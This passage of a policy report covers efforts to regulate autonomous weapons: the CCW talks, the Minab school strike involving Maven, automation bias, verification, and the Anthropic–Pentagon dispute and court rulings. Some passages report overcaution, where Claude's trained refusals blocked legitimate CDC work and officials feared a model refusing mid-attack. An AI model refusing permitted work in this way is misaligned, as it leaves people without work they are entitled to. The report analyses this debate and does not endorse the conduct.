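Russia maintains that the law of war already applies in full to these weapons, that no convincing case exists for further restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. According to the United Nations transcript, it also claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. Austria replied that without common rules there will be a "myriad of national approaches". Türkiye's statement supports Austria's prediction. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that spells out many of the rules on attacks, and it reads each "must" in the expert text as binding a state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations. Under that reading, two states could accept the same text and still have different obligations.

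One practical objection to a ban is that remote control fails when the enemy jams the radio signal, and a drone that can finish the job alone is much more useful than one that crashes. The definition would allow such a drone if the operator had already chosen the particular target, but not if the drone searches for a new one. How much a ban would weaken an army depends on how well such searching works. A Ukrainian drone developer in the article that UNDEF copied says automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. This is one man's experience, from a war in which both sides keep changing their methods.

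The argument that probably moves governments most is that countries that abstain from autonomous weapons will lose to those that don't. There is good evidence that AI speeds up targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. In Iran the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But people approved the targets in all these cases, so they are little evidence of what an army would lose by keeping human approval.

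Faster targeting has not clearly won the war either. By July 2026 the head of US Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the US had mostly run out of targets in Iran, yet the fighting continued into November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Missile defence is the clearest case where seconds decide the outcome, and a two-tier rule can still allow it.

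### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to more than 170, the figure in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

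The New York Times (2026) reported that the school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, on a site that had once been part of the base. Military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven then included it among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, according to a summary in EconoTimes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site.

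The military had chances to catch the error. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. In July, three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

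These accounts rest mostly on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. Palantir, the company behind Maven's main software, says there is no evidence that its product was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Outsiders can't check this without the Pentagon's findings. Palantir's statement and Bloomberg's account may both be true, since software can work as intended and still pass on a wrong label from an old database.

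On the reported facts, a ban on autonomous weapons would almost certainly not have applied to this attack. The expert group's definition requires a system to identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, and here operators apparently intervened and got it wrong. Maven recommended the target, but Bloomberg described it as informing a human decision and did not report that it ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a person made the final decision. The UN mission found that two cruise missiles hit the school, but nothing in the reports suggests that the missiles selected it.

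The ICRC's restriction, which would apply only to autonomous weapons, limits targets to objects that are military by nature. It addresses a very similar mistake, in which the attacker's information isn't updated after a target's status changes. Existing law does cover the strike. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, and Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* points to a failure to take feasible precautions.

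Preventing another Minab would require regulating the software that recommends targets as well as the weapons that hit them. The scope of such a rule would be hard to limit, because planners also use maps, databases and spreadsheets. The rule could work if it placed a duty on the people using the software, for example that nobody may approve a strike on a building until someone has confirmed its current use from recent evidence.

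### Automation bias and nominal approval

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence points against it. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery's crew could have refused to fire, but they had about a minute to decide, and very little in their situation encouraged them to refuse.

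Reviewers in the Iran war were also short of time. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although that is not the time each target got, because many people work in parallel and planners prepare some targets in advance. Still, Bloomberg reported that work on proposed target lists took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier wars, and Feldstein called the window for reviewing targets "exceedingly small". In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports that parts of the company's platform can be automated so that an operator approves a target and the system connects everything from the sensor to the weapon. In trials, soldiers gave approval from a phone or tablet.

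Requiring a human to approve every strike may prevent few mistakes. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 targets and 20 of them are mistakes. Reviewers who catch 90% of the mistakes let two through, while reviewers who catch 10% let 18 through, even though humans approve every strike in both cases. If the mistakes come from an outdated record and the reviewers consult that same record, even very careful people may let nearly all 20 through. More time would not help them much, because they would need a separate source of information, such as a recent photograph or the analyst's note that went unseen before Minab.

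Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. He added that militaries seldom ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, says in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

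The expert group's December draft asked states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", which is hard to enforce. A stricter rule could require armies to insert known errors into the queue of proposed targets during exercises and record how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers approve most of the errors, their approval is a formality. The rule could also give reviewers a minimum time per target and the authority to refuse without justifying the delay. All three measures would slow targeting, so commanders would have to accept fewer strikes per day.

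### Where language models come in

So far, militaries have used language models mainly for planning and target selection. According to CSIS, computer-vision models in Maven mark possible targets in satellite or drone video, and analysts then validate the labels. A language model can answer analysts' plain-English questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help work out possible courses of action. An unnamed official at the US agency that handles satellite imagery said language models had increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

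A weapon's own guidance software usually works differently from a language model. A drone closing on a moving tank needs small, fast onboard software that can track an image or a signal, and generating text would help little with that task.

Anthropic's Claude was running inside Maven when the war began. Accounts conflict about its part in choosing targets. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently was not decisive in selecting the school. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in that strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

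If a model summarises reports about a building and leaves out a line about a school, the analyst may never learn that there was anything to question. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover that mistake as long as a person still approves the strike. Anthropic's contractual refusal to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons does not appear to cover it either.

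## Getting a weapons ban adopted and checking that it is kept

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can add protocols to it, each dealing with one type of weapon. The parties have long decided by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single state objects. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, calls this a de facto veto and notes that the parties last adopted a protocol in 2003, on explosives left behind after wars.

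A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so the United States or Russia could let other states adopt one and not join. They still have reasons to block it. Allies that joined might refuse to take part in operations involving the banned weapons, and foreign buyers might stop ordering them. A widely accepted treaty can also slowly change what courts and other governments regard as lawful, even for states that never joined.

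### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties hold a review conference about every five years. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC said the seventh conference offered the "clearest path available" towards binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. It met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November and ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

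The parties instead told the Group of Governmental Experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some countries had rejected the word "negotiate" but eventually accepted "elaborate", according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026). Whether the instrument will be legally binding is undecided, and the group is to make a recommendation on that in its 2028 report.

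A Japanese news site compared the adopted mandate with the main proposals in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026):

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Group of seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Draft mandate by Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
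| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding document more easily than a treaty as technology changes, and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use it well, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated its position on existing law, according to the legal news site Jurist.

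The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted negotiators to settle the remaining disagreements while drafting a protocol, instead of repeating the debate first. In an August working paper, the ICRC had similarly called the experts' draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. After the conference, it said it regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

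Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist described the 98 slightly more cautiously, as either supporting negotiations on one or being open to them. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports the campaign's worldwide count as 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against.

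Switzerland's foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). This claim has some basis, because under the previous mandate, from 2023, the experts only had to collect elements for a possible instrument, and now they have to write the instrument itself. According to Løvold, Stop Killer Robots had urged governments before the conference to reject any mandate that left the outcome open, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". The states adopted one anyway, and the campaign called it watered down.

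The campaigners' pessimism seems better founded than the ministry's optimism. A binding protocol would need consensus at least twice more, first in the expert group and then among the parties, and nothing suggests that the objectors have changed their minds. At the November conference the parties couldn't even agree on an agenda or rules of procedure. The experts also start from a weaker text than the December 2025 draft. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC pointed out that the final version omits the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, despite its broad support.

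The group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027. It has 20 days of meetings over two years, but the seven states wanted more than that in the first year alone.

### Going through the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single country can block a resolution. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons in each of the past three years.

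| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | The same three, Israel, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | The same five as in 2025 |

Support has been large and fairly stable, but the United States has moved into opposition, and China abstained in 2026. The 2026 resolution called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" but didn't say the instrument must be binding, so a country could vote for it and still prefer voluntary guidelines. This is probably part of why 163 states voted for it while campaigners count only 130 in favour of a binding treaty. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't oblige anyone to act, and three weeks later the Review Conference declined to follow this one.

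The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty itself. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales, at a conference that required consensus. Five days later the Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could try the same approach with whatever text the experts have produced by 2028.

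Adopting a treaty over some states' objections doesn't make those states join it. Russia never signed the Arms Trade Treaty, and the United States signed it but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### A treaty among willing states

Governments that want a ban could also negotiate outside the UN system, as governments did in the 1990s after the CCW restricted but did not ban anti-personnel landmines. In October 1996, Canada invited interested states to write a treaty, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Article 36 urged states in 2021 to begin negotiations on their own if the CCW didn't.

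States that want a ban can write a much stricter text on their own because they don't need the agreement of states that oppose one. For example, the seven-state group could include the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, which had no chance of consensus in Geneva.

The countries most likely to build large autonomous forces would mostly stay out of a treaty banning autonomous weapons. This is a particular concern for Japan, because its neighbours North Korea and Russia voted against the 2026 resolution and China abstained. 日本時事新聞 observes that a treaty without them would restrict Japan's weapons without restricting its neighbours'. In 2024 the Japanese government told the UN that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions, and that the countries with advanced technology needed to take part.

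A treaty among willing states could still hamper states that don't join if it barred members from supplying them, because drone makers buy cameras, chips and software from many countries. But most of these parts have civilian uses, so a supply ban would work better for complete weapons and specialised targeting software than for ordinary components.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

An understanding between the United States and China would need only two governments to agree, and it would cover two of the most important developers of military AI. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

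The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement, under which humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The written statements released after the talks did not include this agreement, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

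Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the main dispute from the Geneva talks remains unresolved. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike, or only that people designed the system and switched it on. Without a written text, neither country could easily accuse the other of breaking its word. Presidents Biden and Xi took a narrower but firmer step in November 2024, when the White House published their shared view that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders already wanted to keep that decision for themselves, and the statement didn't require either army to give up a weapon.

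### Why inspecting a drone shows so little

Suppose two countries have joined a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people, and one suspects the other of cheating. Inspectors visit a drone factory and find airframes, motors, batteries, cameras, radios and small onboard computers, all of which a remotely piloted drone also needs. The computer that stabilises the drone and processes its video may also be able to run software that recognises people, so the inspectors can't tell from the hardware whether a person or software chooses the target.

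The inspectors would then ask to see the software. An army has good reasons to refuse, because an enemy could learn from the code how the drone resists jamming and which objects it fails to recognise. If the army agreed, the inspectors would learn only what was installed on the drones they examined that day. After they left, technicians could load another version in minutes or switch on a hidden function.

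The experts' definition depends on what a weapon can do, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove that anyone used a drone's autonomous mode. They would still have to find that mode on the drone.

They could also try to observe the weapons in combat, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one can follow the same path and hit the same truck. Radio signals can help tell them apart, though not conclusively. A silent drone may be pursuing a target that its operator marked before losing the link, and an autonomous drone can transmit video that nobody watches.

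Reports from Libya show how hard it can be to establish that a weapon attacked autonomously. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces there had used weapons programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The advocacy group Article 36 took this as clear evidence that such weapons were coming into use. But the panel didn't establish that any particular attack had been autonomous, and a drone that can attack on its own may still have been controlled by an operator.

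### Proposed remedies

Legal weapons reviews are the least intrusive option. Additional Protocol I requires its members to check whether each new weapon would break international law. An army may have to test its software's behavior near civilians as part of a review. But the state reviews its own weapon and doesn't have to publish anything, so a rival learns very little from it. A new treaty could require states to share summaries and repeat the review after any software update that changes how a weapon selects targets. This would help careful governments avoid mistakes but would do little to stop cheating.

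Another approach is to keep a record of every engagement. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) describes a version in which the army would store the video, the operator's commands and the time of each command. It would then calculate a hash, a short code derived from the file, and send it to an international body. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but changing the file would give a different hash. If a complaint arose later, the army would hand over the original file, and the body could check that nobody had edited it since the hash arrived.

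This protects military secrets, but it proves only that the file hasn't changed. An army could still record false operator commands or keep no record of some attacks. A jammed drone also can't send back its last few seconds of video, and if it explodes on impact, the onboard copy is usually lost. For these attacks, the most useful evidence would be the timestamped image on which the operator marked the target. Inspectors could at least compare that image with what the drone hit.

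Records are more useful when someone outside the army can compare them with physical evidence. After a suspicious attack, a treaty body could examine the wreckage, recover any surviving memory chips and ask the attacker for the matching file. The country that was attacked often controls the site, which makes access easier but also lets it tamper with the evidence. The attacker would also have to cooperate when it has the most to hide. The Pentagon's delay in releasing its own findings on the Minab school strike suggests how reluctant an army might be to open its files to foreigners.

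A treaty can also restrict features that are visible from outside. Inspectors can count drones and operators more easily than they can interpret code. If 20 operators launch 400 drones that all strike within ten minutes, each operator has an average of 30 seconds per strike, so it is hard to believe that a person selected each target carefully. A rule could therefore cap the number of armed drones per operator, although armies could station extra operators elsewhere or claim that they had.

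Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and resists jamming. These drones can still run autonomous software, but the usual justification for it, that jamming can cut the pilot's link, no longer applies.

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is easier to monitor than a general demand for human control, because witnesses can see whether a drone attacked a person or a tank. But they can't see whether an operator or the drone selected the victim, and remotely piloted drones kill people too, so a dead soldier next to a drone is not evidence of a breach. The ban is easier to check in combination with the other rules. If drones repeatedly kill individuals in places where no radio signal could reach, and the army has no record of an operator choosing them, the accusation starts to look fairly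 strong.

None of these remedies would reliably catch a small number of violations. Together they might detect a large programme that an army runs for months, because some of the people needed to train the crews, write the manuals and buy the drones may talk. That could be enough for a treaty meant to prevent mass use.

### Blinding lasers

Campaigners' favorite precedent is the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which the CCW's parties adopted in 1995, before any army had used such weapons in war. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the protocol, which does not provide for inspections.

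Armies have kept to the protocol on blinding lasers largely because they gave up little. They already had other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and they kept the lasers they cared about, such as those for measuring distance and guiding bombs. The protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so a commander could easily tell which equipment was still allowed. Consensus would also have been impossible if the United States had not come to support the ban.

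Autonomous weapons meet hardly any of these conditions. Armies want drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, and the United States opposes a treaty. Even the narrower ban on weapons that target people would require armies to give up more than the laser ban did, because small drones now kill many soldiers in Ukraine and automating them would reduce the need for trained pilots. Still, the laser ban shows that the CCW can ban a weapon early when the major powers don't mind losing it.

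### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best argument for inspection. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and the treaty's verification body inspects them. This works well for chemicals because inspectors can weigh a stockpile and watch workers destroy it, and because a factory that makes a nerve agent needs particular ingredients in quantities that are hard to explain away. Armies were also willing to give up gas partly because it drifts with the wind and is much less effective against troops with masks.

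Inspection didn't prevent all cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. They could tell because sarin leaves traces in soil and in victims' bodies.

Inspectors cannot weigh software or test for its residue, and an army that deletes its targeting program in front of them can keep a copy on a memory stick. The chemical treaty's methods might still work for a treaty limiting large, expensive autonomous systems with specialised hardware, such as uncrewed warships, but cheap drones are too similar to civilian ones for those methods to work.

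### Landmines

Campaigners for the Mine Ban Treaty had evidence that anyone could understand, because farmers and children were losing legs years after wars had ended. Mines were also cheap weapons that many generals thought they could do without. Members could count and blow up their stockpiles, and a mine found in the ground afterwards was clear physical evidence. The treaty even affected some countries that never joined. The United States, for example, hardly used anti-personnel mines in the quarter century after the treaty opened for signature.

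The harm from autonomous weapons is harder to show than the harm from mines, because the victims' injuries look the same as those from a piloted drone. It is therefore harder to create the public disgust that discouraged countries outside the mine ban treaty from using mines. Løvold reports that a recent survey by the polling company Dynata and the Future of Life Institute found that 94% of British respondents support a treaty on AI weapons. But the institute campaigns for such a treaty, and agreeing with a pollster is much easier than putting pressure on a government for years.

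The Mine Ban Treaty has also weakened where members feel threatened by a neighbour that never joined. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave. ThePrint attributes their withdrawals to Russian threats. If Russia stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, these countries would be in the same position, and they would probably want autonomous drones more than they wanted mines.

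Drafters can make a treaty harder to leave. The Mine Ban Treaty lets a member withdraw after six months' notice, but if the member is at war when the six months end, it can't leave until the war is over. A country that fears an invasion therefore has a reason to leave while it is still at peace. A longer notice period would give other members more time to respond, but it might also deter vulnerable countries from joining.

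## Writing limits on military use into a supplier's contract

A company that sells AI to an army can restrict how it is used without waiting for a treaty. It can prohibit a use in the contract, train the model to decline it, or turn down a request for a special version.

### How a supplier can withhold a use

A contract can name the forbidden purposes precisely, but the supplier has to find out about a breach before it can act, which is difficult when the customer works in secret. One example is Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contractual limits on military use and could not read the military's prompts. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't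 see the scores and the tool couldn't block anything.

Trained refusals work even when the supplier can't see how its model is being used, but they are less precise. They can block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged more suitable access. Trained refusals can also miss the use they were meant to stop, because someone who wants help with targeting can split the job into steps that look like ordinary image sorting.

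Military customers often want a custom version of a model with fewer refusals, and a supplier can decline to build it. Declining may delay the customer, but contractors can still build targeting software around the standard model. Anthropic built a custom version, and by January 2026 its terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

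### Two prohibitions and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The terms for the Department of War (the Pentagon) always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", and for two years these prohibitions caused no recorded trouble. The department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it the contract worth up to $200 million.

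In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every usage limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two prohibitions. In emails to the department, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

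On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

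Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The war with Iran began the following day, while Claude was still running inside Maven.

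### The designation and the removal order

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes. His reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael cited the company's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to change the model's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record link this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and say that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir.

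Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. But Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and nobody has pointed to any step the company took to prevent it. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

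The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from department systems within 180 days. The San Francisco court dates this order to 5 March and the appeals court in Washington to 6 March.

### The San Francisco ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the 2018 statute can go only to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August.

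Lin's case concerned section 3252, a procurement law that grew out of a 2010 concern about attacks on military computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a law about covert acts, but Anthropic had argued for its terms openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

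The government's technical argument also changed during the case. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the military has deployed it. The government did not dispute this, and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the department and its cloud providers test every new version, and that the department decides when to deploy it.

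For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without those statements. Lin relied heavily on Michael's memorandum, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. The limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security problem, so she did not believe that the contract dispute alone explained the punishment.

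Lin also found that the department had skipped required steps. It gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and the record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The department's own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, had written it. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Lin rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere.

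### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

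This designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its operation. The majority, Judges Katsas and Rao, used a dictionary meaning of "manipulate", "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). They took "deny" to mean simply declining to grant or allow something. CCIA, a technology trade association, joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

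Under those two meanings, a company that trains its model to decline certain tasks manipulates the model to deny a function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote kill switch didn't sway the majority either, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour again in each new version and the military can't keep using an old one forever.

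The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its advocacy. The majority treated the lack of advance notice as harmless because Anthropic received the department's materials on 19 March and responded to them, and Hegseth rejected the company's request for reconsideration on 3 June.

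Judge Henderson dissented on the meaning of "manipulate". Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it, which here include "sabotage" and "maliciously". She concluded that the act covers deceptive and deliberately subversive conduct, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

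Her reading seems better. Every large AI company trains its models to decline some requests, so on the majority's reading almost any of them could qualify. The Secretary would still have to find that the risk threatens national security, but judges defer heavily to the government on that.

| | San Francisco court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
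| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Need for a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| No notice beforehand | Unlawful | Harmless, given the later chance to respond |
| Result | Struck down the designation, and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | The military can keep Claude out of its own supply chain |

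Both courts could be right about the statutes, because the definitions differ. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts disagree more directly about the government's motive, although Lin was also judging the president's and Hegseth's posts, which contained most of the insults.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The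 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that suppliers' limits weaken democratic control of the military. Voters can remove a president who wages war badly, and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a chief executive whose terms of service limit what soldiers may do. If every supplier added its own conditions, the military's rules would depend on which company built which part of a system.

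Soldiers also have to know how their equipment will behave. Suppose a ship's crew uses a model to sort radar contacts, and during a missile attack the model classifies the request as autonomous warfare and refuses it. The crew may have no time to rephrase it. The D.C. Circuit's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Government lawyers told Lin that models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware. Thayer, who had filed a brief on the government's side, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a vendor creates uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses.

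The wording of Anthropic's prohibition adds to this worry. The definition from the Geneva talks includes automatic missile defence, and a commander could reasonably wonder whether "lethal autonomous warfare" does too.

Anthropic's side of the argument starts from the fact that the company trained and tested Claude, so it should know better than most customers where the model fails. An engine maker isn't making defence policy when it refuses to certify a small-aircraft engine for a bomber. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from an understanding of how the models behave, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise.

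A company may also decline work it thinks is wrong, even if the product would perform perfectly. Better testing would not answer this objection. It probably applies more to surveillance than to weapons, since a model could be very good at compiling files on millions of Americans. Anthropic objected on both moral and reliability grounds.

Both sides can accept that an elected government decides how to fight and a private company decides what to sell. The government's case is therefore a strong reason to find another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth did in his post.

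The surviving designation falls somewhere in between. The department argued that ending its own contract would not be enough, because other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the department. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every such use. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules already offered ways to deal with subcontractors.

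### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes. Under the contract language it published, the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against the deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would provide the models only through the cloud and run its own safety software there. Amodei called this software "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

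The weapons clause is weaker than it sounds because the department policy it refers to, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each strike. If the department changes the policy, the limits in the clause change too. The safety software may matter more in practice because it gives OpenAI some ability to see and block requests, an ability Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov.

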